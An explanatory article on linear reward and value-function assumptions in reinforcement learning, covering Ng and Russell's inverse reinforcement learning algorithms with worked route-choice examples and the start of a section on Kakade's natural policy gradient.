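# Linear Rewards and Linear Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning: Ng and Russell's Reward Inference, Kakade's Natural Policy Gradient and What Followed

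## Rewards and values as weighted sums of features

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. The reward is a number it receives at each step, and the value of a situation is the total reward it can expect from there on. Realistic problems contain too many situations to write down a reward and a value for each, so researchers often assume that one or the other is a weighted sum of a few measurable quantities, called features. For a car, the features might be its speed, its distance to the kerb and whether it has just hit something. Such a function is linear in its features, and a handful of weights can replace a table with millions of entries.

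In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out how to infer a reward from observed behaviour. When there were too many situations to list, they assumed the reward was linear. A year later, Sham Kakade proved that the natural policy gradient, a direction in which to adjust an agent's behaviour, is the weight vector of a linear value function. His result concerns the value rather than the reward, and a linear reward does not guarantee a linear value.

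### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R, a discount factor γ (gamma) of at least 0 and below 1, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the present state and action.

Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2003), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, give the example of a system administrator who maintains a network of computers. She earns money at every step for each working machine, she can reboot one machine at a time, and a failed machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. The state is the list of which machines work. With 40 machines there are 41 actions (reboot one of them, or do nothing) and about a trillion states, but her reward is a sum of only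 40 terms, one per machine.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less: a reward t steps away counts γ to the power t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 at every step for ever adds up to 10. Three quantities then describe how good a policy is:

```
value:         V^π(s)   = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + … ],  starting at s₀ = s
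action value:  Q^π(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)
advantage:     Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)
```

E is the average over the randomness in the environment and the policy, and the sum in the middle line runs over next states s′. The action value is the expected total if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The advantage is how much the agent gains on average by taking a instead of following π for that one step, so it is negative for actions worse than the policy's average.

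The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value that any policy can reach from s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

```
V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]
```

For a fixed policy the "max" disappears, because the policy already specifies how to act. As Guestrin and colleagues point out, the value of a fixed policy solves a set of linear equations, while the optimal value solves non-linear ones. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out the solution for a fixed policy. In the notation used here it is V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where r lists the policy's reward in each state and P is the table of transition probabilities under that policy. Because the matrix multiplying r does not contain the reward, doubling the reward doubles the value, and adding two rewards adds their values.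 *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives the same fact from the linearity of expectation, the rule that the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It holds in every finite MDP, with or without features.

### From rewards to feature totals

Features are used when the table r becomes too long to handle. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example. A driver trades off a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for driving well. They could list the things that matter, so they collected these into a vector φ (phi), with each feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They then assumed that the true reward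 is w·φ(s), the sum of the features, each multiplied by its unknown weight in w.

The value of a policy from its starting state then takes three lines:

```
V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]
     = E[ Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ]
     = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]  =  w·μ(π)
```

The middle line replaces the reward by its weighted sum. The last line moves w outside the average, which is valid because w is the same at every step and in every run. The remaining average is a vector μ(π) (mu), the expected discounted total of each feature when the agent follows π. Abbeel and Ng call these totals the feature expectations. The derivation is the same if the features also depend on the action.

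Everything that makes the problem difficult (the dynamics, the chance events, the long horizon) is captured in μ(π), and w contains all the preferences. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) makes the same separation at a finer level. It counts how often a policy visits each state-action pair, discounting later visits, and multiplies each count by the reward for that pair. The counts do not depend on the reward, so once μ(π) has been computed, the policy can be evaluated under any new weights with one multiplication per feature. Methods that reuse values when the weights change build on this property.

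Abbeel and Ng note that if an agent tosses a fair coin once at the start to choose between two policies, and follows the chosen one to the end, its expected feature totals are the average of the two policies' totals. This again follows from linearity of expectation. With a biased coin, the agent can reach any point on the line segment between the two policies' totals.

### A driver with three routes

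As a small example for checking the formulas, suppose a driver chooses once among three routes, and only speed and safety matter. The routes' totals, written as (speed, safety), are A = (4,0), B = (0,4) and C = (3,3), so A is fast and dangerous, B is slow and safe, and C is fairly good on both. The driver has no further choices to make and the totals already include any discounting, so each route's pair of numbers is its μ. Real route choice is more complicated. Rawat and Rust describe a model of how drivers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips.

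Suppose the driver cares equally about both features, with weights (0.5, 0.5). Route A is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, route B is also worth 2, and route C is worth 3, so the driver takes C. If the driver picked each route with probability one third, the value of that policy would be 7/3, and the advantages of A, B and C over it would be −1/3, −1/3 and 2/3.

| Weights (speed, safety) | Route A | Route B | Route C | Best route | Optimal value |
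|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 3 | A | 4 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 3 | B | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 6 | C | 6 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 3 | C | 3 |

In the first three rows, each route's column adds up. Route C is worth 3 to a driver who wants only speed, 3 to a driver who wants only safety, and 6 to a driver who wants both at full weight. The last column does not add up, because the optimal values for speed and safety sum to 8, but the optimal value for weights (1,1) is 6. The 4 for speed comes from route A and the 4 for safety comes from route B, and a driver can take only one route. Adding optimal values computed separately for each feature therefore gives an upper limit on the optimal value for the combination, and the limit is exact only when one policy is best for every feature at once.

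In the bottom two rows, halving both weights halves every value but doesn't change the choice. Only the ratio of the weights affects behaviour, so we can make them sum to one. If p is the weight on speed and 1 − p the weight on safety, route A is worth 4p, route B is worth 4 − 4p, and route C is always worth 3. The driver should take B when p is below 1/4, A when p is above 3/4, and C in between. An onlooker who sees the driver take C can therefore infer that p lies between 1/4 and 3/4, which is the kind of inference Ng and Russell set out to make.

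### The shape of the optimal value

As p increases, the optimal value falls in a straight line from 4 to 3, stays at 3, and then rises in a straight line back to 4. Every finite MDP with a linear reward gives a graph of this general kind. The graph is piecewise linear and convex, meaning that it never rises above the line segment between any two of its points.

Each policy's value, w·μ(π), is a linear function of the weights, so its graph is a straight line (a plane, with more features). The optimal value at each w is the highest of these values. For any weights some deterministic policy is optimal, and a finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, so the graph of V* is the upper edge of finitely many planes. V* is also convex. If w̄ is halfway between w₁ and w₂, the policy that is best at w̄ has a value there equal to the average of its values at w₁ and w₂, and neither of those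 values can exceed the optimal value at the same weights. So V* at w̄ is at most the average of V* at w₁ and V* at w₂. For the driver, the optimal value halfway between (1,0) and (0,1) is 3, and the average of the optimal values at the two ends is 4.

Park and colleagues prove both properties separately for each state. To prove convexity, they start from any guess at the values and apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation once. The best action for a weighted average of two rewards cannot yield more than the same weighted average of what the best action for each reward would yield, so the convexity inequality holds after one application. They show that it still holds after any number of applications, and repeated application converges to V*.

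*A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses the fact that the feature totals achievable by all policies, random ones included, fill a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. For the driver it is the triangle with corners A, B and C. The weights set a direction, and the best policy is the one whose totals lie furthest in that direction. These totals are always at a corner, or anywhere on an edge or face when its corners tie. A small change in direction usually leaves the same corner best, so behaviour stays the same while the value changes at a constant rate given by that corner's feature totals. A large enough change makes the best policy switch abruptly to another corner. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls a set of policies that contains a best one for every choice of weights a convex coverage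 set.

A policy can be optimal for no weighting of the features even when no other single policy is at least as good on every feature. Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, imagine a guinea pig in a maze with four stashes of food, whose amounts of hay and carrot are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). A guinea pig that puts more than 0.6 of its weight on hay should go to the pure hay, one that puts more than 0.6 on carrot should go to the pure carrot, and the rest should go to the (0.6, 0.6) stash. None should go to (0.7, 0.4), although no other single stash is at least as good on both foods. Choosing the pure hay at random one time in four and the (0.6, 0.6) stash otherwise yields (0.7, 0.45) on average, which is the same amount of hay and more carrot.

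The number of flat pieces in the graph depends on the problem. Barrett and Narayanan observe that, in the worst case, every deterministic policy is best for some weights. The number of such policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so three actions and ten states give 59,049. In their own test, an agent on a small grid gathered two kinds of resource while avoiding two enemy squares, and only six policies were ever optimal for non-negative weights.

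### Three assumptions that share a name

The formula w·μ(π) is linear in the weights, for one policy and one starting point. The term "linear value function" usually means instead that a single list of weights, applied to the features of each state, gives the value of every state.

- Linear reward: R(s) = w·φ(s) in every state.
- Linear policy value: for a particular policy π, some weights v give V^π(s) = v·φ(s) in every state.
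- Linear optimal value: some weights u give V*(s) = u·φ(s) in every state.

A linear reward implies neither of the others, as a small road example shows. Suppose the driver is in one of two slow lanes, north or south, and only the north lane has an exit to a motorway. Every trip ends in a car park, where nothing more happens. The only feature is 1 on the motorway and 0 elsewhere. The reward equals this feature, so it is exactly linear with weight 1. Let γ be 0.9.

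A driver who never takes the exit gets values of 0 on the north lane, 0 on the south lane and 1 on the motorway. These equal the feature, so this policy's value is linear. A driver who takes the exit gets 0.9 on the north lane, 0 on the south lane and 1 on the motorway. No weight on the feature can produce those numbers, because the two lanes have the same feature but different values. Adding a constant as a second feature does not help, since the lanes would still have identical features. Taking the exit is optimal, so the optimal value is not linear, even though the reward and the value of never exiting are.

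The value would still be linear if the features of a state were the feature totals that the driver will collect from there (0.9, 0 and 1). But these totals change with the policy, and computing them is about as hard as computing the value itself.

Parr, Li and colleagues (2008), in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, worked out exactly what goes missing. They looked at the standard method of fitting a linear value function to a fixed policy, and at the fit's Bellman error: the reward in a state, plus γ times the fitted value of the next state, minus the fitted value of the present one. An exact value function has a Bellman error of zero everywhere. Their theorem splits the error in two:

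```
Bellman error = reward error + γ × (error in predicting the next features) × fitted weights
```

The reward error is the part of the reward that the features cannot express. The prediction error is the part of the next step's expected features that is not a linear function of the present ones. A linear reward removes the reward error but not the prediction error. On the road with the exit, the best linear prediction of the next feature is 0 everywhere, because the only state with a non-zero feature leads to the car park. For a driver on the north lane who takes the exit, the next feature is 1, so the prediction error is 1. The fitted weight is also 1, so the Bellman error is 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9, which is the value missing from the linear fit at the north lane.

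A linear value function does not imply a linear reward either. Parr and colleagues use the true value function as the only feature. The value is then linear in the feature, but outside trivial problems the reward is not. The linear model makes errors in predicting both the reward and the next feature value, and these errors cancel each other. In the road example, this feature equals 0.9 on the north lane and 1 on the motorway, while the reward is 0 and 1, so no multiple of the feature matches the reward in both places.

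If the reward and the features' expected next values are both linear in the current features, both errors vanish and the policy's value is exactly linear. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) studies a linear MDP, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are linear in features of the state and action. The action value is the reward plus the expected value of the next state. Both parts are linear in the same features, so every policy's action value is linear, including the optimal policy's. The paper also proves that, under mild conditions, the Bellman update turns linear functions into linear functions for all policies only if the transitions are linear.

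Assuming only that action values are linear, without assuming anything about transitions, is weaker than assuming a linear MDP. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) notes that this weaker assumption would not be enough for its algorithms, which need to apply the update to functions outside the linear class in order to explore. The scope of a paper's theorems therefore depends on whether it assumes a linear reward, linear values or a linear MDP.

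### Origins

Linear value functions are older than reinforcement learning as a field. In the early 1960s, limited memory and computing time made large tables of values impractical. A table over a grid with N points in each of d dimensions has N to the power d entries, so 100 points in each of four dimensions make 100 million. Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. In *Polynomial approximation*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Bellman, Kalaba and Kotkin (1962) tried replacing the table with polynomials. They applied the idea to allocation problems, in which someone divides a limited resource among competing uses, in one and two dimensions. Their FORTRAN programs used Legendre polynomials, a standard family that begins 1, x, (3x² − 1)/2. The value is then a weighted sum of these polynomials, and the computer stores only the weights. Such a value function is called linear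 because it is linear in the polynomials, even though the polynomials themselves can be curved. The work appeared in a journal the next year under the same title (Bellman, Kalaba and Kotkin, 1963), and Guestrin and colleagues list it first among their sources for linear value functions.

The idea of working backwards from behaviour to reward comes from control engineering. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, started from a control law, the engineer's term for a policy, and looked for all the performance indices under which that law is optimal. A performance index is the equivalent of a reward, usually written as a loss to minimise. Kalman gave a complete analysis for systems with linear dynamics, a linear control law, a single control variable, measurable state variables, and a quadratic loss with constant coefficients.

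A loss of that form is a weighted sum of squares and products of the variables, so it is linear in those features. The optimal value in such a system is also quadratic in the state. In linear–quadratic control, the reward and the optimal value are therefore both linear if the features are squares and products. Even then, the answer to Kalman's question is never a single loss, because doubling every coefficient of the loss leaves the optimal control law unchanged.

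## Ng and Russell, 2000: recovering a reward from optimal behaviour

Kalman had inferred losses from behaviour for one class of control systems. Stuart Russell posed the general problem for reinforcement learning in 1998. In his definition, reproduced in Fischer's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2012), an observer has measurements of an agent's behaviour over time "in a variety of circumstances", measurements of what the agent senses, and a model of the environment, including the agent's body. The observer must find the reward that the agent is optimising. Two years later, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* formalised the problem and gave three algorithms for solving it. In the basic version, the observer knows the agent's policy and everything about the Markov decision process except the reward, and assumes that the policy is optimal.

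### Why infer a reward at all

One of the two uses Ng and Russell had in mind was scientific. Researchers who model an animal as a reward-maximiser usually have to guess the reward, and lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples. A bee might weigh nectar against flying distance and danger, but researchers don't know the weights. The same is true of people. Arora and Doshi's (2018) survey defines inverse reinforcement learning as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour.

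The other use was apprenticeship learning, in which machines learn from demonstrations. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, asks what you are optimising when you ride a bicycle. Most people can demonstrate the skill, but few could write down its reward. Parr thinks the approach makes less obvious sense in finance, where costs and rewards already correspond to something real.

A machine could also copy the demonstrator's actions directly, without any reward. Ng and Russell preferred to infer the reward because they considered it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A policy learned on one set of roads gives no action for a new road, but someone who has the reward and an updated map can plan again. This argument holds only if the inferred reward is close to the true one, which fitting the demonstrations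 does not guarantee.

### The characterisation theorem

Ng and Russell let the reward depend only on the state, so R is a list of N numbers, one per state. For each action a, P_a is a table whose row for state s gives the chance of landing in each next state. To shorten the notation, they relabel the actions in every state so that the observed policy always takes the action called a1. The policy is then optimal exactly when

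```
(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0     in every component, for every other action a
```

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the proof. A policy is optimal exactly when its action in every state has the highest action value, calculated using the policy's own values V for the next states. (V then satisfies the Bellman equation for the optimal value, which has only one solution.) The action value of a in state s is R(s) plus γ times the average of V over the next states. R(s) is the same for every action, so it drops out of the comparison, as does γ if it is above 0. This leaves the condition that P_a1·V is at least P_a·V in every component. The value of a fixed policy is (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R, and substituting this for V gives the theorem.

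The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each entry of the inverse matrix is the expected number of visits to a state s′, with later visits counting for less, when the agent starts in s and always takes a1. Multiplying these counts by R gives the value of each state. The first bracket is the change in the next state's probabilities when the agent takes a1 instead of a. Each component of the product is therefore how much taking a1 instead of a raises the expected value of the next state, assuming the agent always takes a1 afterwards.

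If every component is strictly positive, the policy is the only optimal one. Fischer claims uniqueness under the weaker condition with "≥", which cannot be right, because a reward of zero satisfies that condition and makes every policy optimal.

The road with the motorway exit is small enough to check by hand. It has four states: the north lane, the south lane, the motorway and the car park. On the north lane, a1 means taking the exit to the motorway, and the alternative leads to the car park. In the other three states the driver has no real choice, so both actions lead to the car park and the first bracket is zero. With γ = 0.9, the car park is worth 10 times its own reward, because the driver stays there for ever. The motorway is worth its own reward plus 9 times the car park's. Subtracting one value from the other leaves a single condition:

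```
R(motorway) − R(car park) ≥ 0
```

So a driver who takes the exit reveals one inequality about four unknown numbers. The rewards of the two lanes do not appear in it, because the driver has already collected the current lane's reward before choosing and never returns to either lane.

### Degeneracy

R = 0 passes the test in every decision process and for every policy, because multiplying any matrix by a vector of zeros gives zeros. Juneja (2020), reviewing the paper, notes that any constant reward passes too. If every state gives the same reward, every state has the same value, so no action can improve on another. The problem as Russell posed it therefore always has the worthless solution R = 0.

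Many other rewards also satisfy the conditions. The conditions are linear inequalities with zero on the right-hand side, so multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution, and so does adding two solutions. The solutions form a cone with flat sides and its tip at R = 0. Ng and Russell called the existence of this large set degeneracy, and in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* they treated it as the key issue for all three algorithms.

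The driver with three routes gives a cone that fits on a sheet of paper. The routes' totals of speed and safety are A = (4,0), B = (0,4) and C = (3,3), and the driver takes C. Comparing C with the other two gives

```
C against A:   3·w_safety − w_speed ≥ 0
C against B:   3·w_speed − w_safety ≥ 0
```

As before, the choice of C shows only that neither weight exceeds three times the other. The weights (1, 1), (1, 0.4), (3, 1) and (0, 0) all satisfy this condition.

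### The linear programme for a finite state space

To pick one reward from the cone, Ng and Russell added a preference: the observed policy should beat the alternatives by as much as possible. In each state they took the gap between the value of a1 and the value of the next-best action, and they maximised the sum of these gaps, or margins, over all states. They also preferred rewards that are small and mostly zero, so they subtracted a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards (the L1 norm, written ‖R‖₁). Apart from a constant factor of γ on the margins, the whole problem is:

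```
maximise    Σ over states i of  min over a ≠ a1 of  [ (P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ]  −  λ‖R‖₁
subject to  (P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0     for every a ≠ a1
            |R(i)| ≤ R_max                       for every state i
```

P_a(i) is the row of P_a for state i. The last line limits the scale of the reward. Without it, doubling the reward would double the objective, so there would be no maximum if λ were small enough.

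This can be written as a linear programme, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, even though the objective contains a minimum. The standard trick is to add a variable t for each state and require it to be no larger than any of that state's gaps. Maximising the sum of the t's then raises each one to the smallest gap. The absolute values need one more variable per state, which must be at least R(i) and at least −R(i). A grid of 25 squares with four actions gives 75 variables and 75 optimality conditions, plus the constraints on the new variables, which is a small problem for standard software.

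Fischer reports that λ has a threshold, λ₀, below which the best reward is bounded away from zero and above which it is R = 0. This follows from the cone, because scaling a reward scales its margins and its penalty by the same factor. If some admissible reward has a positive score, scaling it up raises the score, so the best reward has an entry at the limit R_max. If no admissible reward has a positive score, the best reward is zero. The threshold is therefore the largest ratio of total margin to total absolute reward among admissible rewards. A value just below λ₀ seems the natural choice, since it gives the simplest reward that is not zero everywhere.

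On the motorway road, the total margin is R(motorway) − R(car park). With R_max = 1 and any positive λ below 1, the best solution assigns +1 to the motorway, −1 to the car park and 0 to both lanes. The true reward was +1 for the motorway and 0 elsewhere. The penalty correctly set the lanes to 0, although the behaviour gave no information about them. But the −1 for the car park is an artefact of maximising the margin, which it doubles, and no observation supports or contradicts it.

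### What the margin does to the driver's weights

For the three routes, the two gaps are the left-hand sides of the inequalities above, and they add up to twice the sum of the weights. If no weight may exceed 1, the sum of the gaps is at most 4, so the smaller gap is at most 2. Only the weights (1,1) reach that limit, so maximising the smaller gap returns (1,1).

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0.4), so the driver cares two and a half times as much about speed as about safety. Route C is then worth 4.2 and route A is worth 4, so the driver takes C, which is better by only 0.2. The method still returns equal weights, because they would give C a larger margin.

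The L1 penalty does not help here, because no value of λ changes the ratio between the weights. The smaller gap cannot exceed the sum of the two weights, so the objective is at most (1 − λ) times that sum. With λ below 1 the answer is still (1,1), and with λ above 1 it becomes (0,0).

As long as A, B and C are the only routes, the error doesn't change the choice, because C is the best route under both sets of weights. The error matters once a fourth route opens, say a slow and very safe route D with totals (1,6).

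| Route | (Speed, safety) | Value at true weights (1, 0.4) | Value at inferred weights (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| B | (0, 4) | 1.6 | 4 |
| C | (3, 3) | 4.2 | 6 |
| D | (1, 6) | 3.4 | 7 |

A navigation system that had learned (1,1) would send the driver along D, even though D is worth 3.4 to this driver and C is worth 4.2. A reward was supposed to be more useful than a copied policy in this case.

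More varied behaviour narrows the cone. If an observer sees the driver take C even though D is open, the weights must also satisfy a third condition, 2·w_speed − 3·w_safety ≥ 0. Maximising the smallest of the three gaps now gives (1, 0.5), which is much closer to the truth. Watching the driver choose C among the original three routes a thousand more times would not have changed the result, so the variety of circumstances that Russell mentions matters more than the amount of data.

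### Other ways to exclude the zero reward

Later authors kept the theorem but replaced the heuristic. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) requires every gap to be strictly positive and casts the search as a form of support vector machine, a standard method for separating data by a margin. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, use the same kind of programme, which finds the weights with the smallest L1 norm for which every gap is at least 1. This rules out all-zero weights and leaves no λ to tune. For the three original routes, the programme gives weights of (0.5, 0.5), the same ratio as before.

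The strict version has no solution if two actions lead to the same place in some state, as on the motorway road, because the gap between them is zero whatever R is. Ng and Russell's version still works there. A soft margin is a compromise between the two. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives one in which each pair of state and alternative action has its own slack variable, which lets the gap fall short of 1. This formulation also treats the values V as unknowns alongside the weights, which avoids inverting a matrix first.

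Another option is to add a bad example. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) picks, from the rewards that fit the expert, the one that maximises the gap between the expert's policy and a second policy, chosen because it is suboptimal. This excludes the zero reward, which gives no gap. The choice of bad example strongly affects the result. With the three original routes and weights of at most 1, using A as the bad example gives (1/3, 1), a driver who cares mostly about safety, and using B gives (1, 1/3), the reverse, though both explain the choice of C.

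### Features for large state spaces

When the state is a position and a speed, R is no longer a finite list of numbers. Searching over all possible functions would require the calculus of variations, which Juneja reports Ng and Russell judged impractical as an algorithm. They instead assumed a linear reward, R(s) = α·φ(s), with d known features and d unknown weights α. For a fixed policy, the value is then the same weighted sum of V₁, …, V_d, where V_i is the value the policy would have if feature i alone were the reward. The observer estimates these d value functions once, by any available method. Every comparison between a1 and another action is then a linear inequality in the weights, so linear programming applies again.

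Two difficulties remain. First, there are infinitely many states and so infinitely many conditions, so Ng and Russell imposed the conditions only on a large finite sample of states, S₀. Second, the linear family may contain no reward, apart from zero, that makes the observed policy optimal. For example, if the guinea pig of the previous section goes to the stash with 0.7 units of hay and 0.4 of carrot, no weights on hay and carrot, positive or negative, explain the choice except (0,0).

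Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations and charged for them:

```
maximise    Σ over s in S₀ of  min over a ≠ a1 of  p( E[V(s′) | s, a1] − E[V(s′) | s, a] )
subject to  |α_i| ≤ 1     for every feature i
where       p(x) = x if x ≥ 0,  and  p(x) = 2x if x < 0
```

When the observed action comes out worse in a state, the objective doubles the shortfall. The factor of 2 was a heuristic choice. More than 2 units of extra margin elsewhere outweigh a violation of size 1 in one state, so the returned reward can leave the observed policy suboptimal in some sampled states. Since p(x) is the smaller of x and 2x, the trick with extra variables still works.

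Dexter and colleagues found conditions under which checking a finite set of states is enough. They take states between −1 and 1 and place check points along the interval. If the gap between actions changes slowly enough across states, a gap that is large enough at every check point stays positive between them. When even the best reward separates the actions only slightly, the points must be closer together and the transition estimates more accurate. If k basis functions describe the transitions well, a sample size on the order of k² log(k/δ) suffices to recover a correct reward with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem assumes that the observer knows the policy exactly and that some reward makes it strictly optimal.

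Dexter and colleagues also give a reason to accept a linear reward. If the same basis functions describe the transitions, and some reward makes the policy optimal, then a weighted sum of those functions also makes it optimal. Any part of a reward that the functions cannot express averages to zero over the possible next states, so it never affects a comparison between actions. The sum may need infinitely many terms, and an engineer who hand-picks five features for a car has no such guarantee. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (2024) uses linear programming duality to characterise, without choosing features, all sufficiently smooth costs under which an expert is optimal when states and actions are continuous.

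### Learning from sampled trajectories

The first two algorithms need the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never visits. An observer of real drivers has only a set of recorded trips. For this case Ng and Russell compared whole policies from a common starting point s₀. Averaging over the recorded trips gives an estimate of the feature expectations μ, and so of the demonstrations' value, α·μ, under any weights. The algorithm builds up a set of rival policies:

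1. Start with one policy chosen at random, and estimate its feature totals by simulation.
2. Find weights between −1 and 1 that maximise the sum of p(demonstrator's value − rival's value) over all rivals so far, with the same double charge for negative differences.
3. Compute the best policy for the reward with those weights.
4. Add it to the rivals and return to step 2, until the reward seems satisfactory.

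The algorithm takes two rounds on the three routes. Suppose the first rival, chosen at random, is A. The difference between C and A is 3·w_safety − w_speed, which is largest at weights of (−1, 1), for a driver who likes safety and dislikes speed. That driver's best route is B, so B joins the rivals. The objective is now p(3·w_safety − w_speed) + p(3·w_speed − w_safety). The old weights score 4 against A and −4 against B, which p doubles to −8, for a total of −4. Weights of (1, 1) score 2 against each rival, for a total of 4, which is the maximum. The best route under these weights is C, the same as in the demonstration.

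Step 3 takes the most computation, because every round requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem. The loop also has no proof of convergence and no precise stopping rule. Abbeel and Ng kept the loop in their 2004 algorithms and supplied both.

### The experiments

Ng and Russell tested each algorithm on a problem with a known reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, a public reimplementation by Shaz-5, describes the three set-ups.

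Ng and Russell tested the finite-state programme on a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the lower left corner and heads for the upper right, where the episode ends. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Only the goal square carries a reward. According to The Gradient, which reprints the paper's plots, the estimated reward became simpler as λ increased. In Shaz-5's rerun, the reward inferred from a trained agent closely approximated the true one. The grid is a favourable test because the L1 penalty favours rewards that are zero in almost every square, and the true reward is zero everywhere except the goal.

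Ng and Russell tested the version with features on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must reach the top of a hill. The state is the car's continuous position and velocity, and the true reward is −1 per step until the car arrives. The features were 26 bell-shaped (Gaussian) functions of position, so the fitted reward could not depend on velocity. The true reward doesn't depend on velocity either, and the fitted reward captured its structure. Fischer considers the fit very close.

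The test of the trajectory version used a continuous form of the grid, a unit square in which each action moves the agent 0.2 in the intended direction, plus noise. The true reward is 1 in the corner square from 0.8 to 1 on both axes, and 0 elsewhere. The agent can leave this corner, whereas it could not leave the goal in the first grid. The features were two-dimensional Gaussians. Shaz-5 describes the solutions as reasonable.

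In all three problems the true reward takes only two values, so none of them tests whether the method can distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 0.4. O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this kind of distinction on another five-by-five grid, where the centre was worth 1, the squares to its left and right 0.95, and everything else −1. The agent again moved at random 30% of the time. O'Briant ran a variant of the trajectory algorithm 20 times for each amount of data. The average estimate for the squares worth 0.95 was 0.05 with 100 observed steps, 0.55 with 500 and 0.10 with 1,000, so ten times as much data barely improved the estimate. In a grid with five rewards to estimate, and a different model of the agent's randomness, the method typically estimated the true values (1, 0.36, 0.36, 0.33, −1) as (1, 0, 0, 0, −1).

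O'Briant explains that a linear programme has its optimum at a corner of the region it searches. In that variant, the region is a box and the objective treats each reward separately, so every estimate must be −1, 0 or 1. Ng and Russell's version is somewhat less rigid, because its double penalty for violations creates additional corners. With A, B and D as the rivals to C, it gives weights of (1, 1/3), while the true weights were (1, 0.4). But the answer is still at an extreme point of the data, here the point where the driver would be indifferent between C and A.

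### Problems left open

According to The Gradient, Ng and Russell expected there to be useful heuristics other than the margin and the L1 penalty, and named suboptimal agents as an important problem for further work. Fischer adds that the method does not account for errors in measuring what the agent senses or for noise in the agent's decisions.

The theorem is especially brittle in this respect, because a few odd choices can cancel the evidence from many others. Suppose the driver takes C on 98 days out of 100, A on one day and B on one day. If all these choices are optimal, the three routes must be equally good, and only the weights (0,0) make them so.

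The trajectory algorithm does better because it works with averages and penalises violations without forbidding them. It still returns (1,1) for this driver, but it also returns (1,1) for a driver who takes C nine days out of ten, A on the tenth and never B. Those lapses are informative, since a driver with weights of (1, 0.4) loses only 0.2 by slipping to A but 2.6 by slipping to B. Using them requires a model of how likely an agent is to make mistakes of different sizes, and machine-learning researchers began building such models into inverse reinforcement learning in 2007.

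## Kakade, 2001: the natural policy gradient as the weights of a linear value function

Ng and Russell inferred rewards from behaviour, whereas in most of reinforcement learning the agent observes its rewards and has to find good behaviour. In the 1990s the usual approach was to fit a value function to experience and then act greedily, choosing in each state the action with the highest estimated value. This worked well in some applications, but researchers had found very small problems in which it was bound to fail.

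### Fitted values that grow without bound

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1996), in *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming*, gave an example with two states. State 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 always leads back to itself. Every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The only feature equals 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. With a single weight ω, the estimated values are ω and 2ω, which equal the true values when ω = 0.

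Suppose the learner starts at ω = 1 and updates only state 1. The reward there is 0 and the next state's estimated value is 2ω, so the new estimate for state 1 is 2γω. The estimate for state 1 is the weight itself, so each update multiplies the weight by 2γ. If γ is above 1/2, the weight grows without bound. With γ = 0.9, it goes from 1 to 1.8, 3.24 and 5.83 in three updates. The two states share a weight, so raising the estimate for state 1 also raises the estimate for state 2, which raises the next target.

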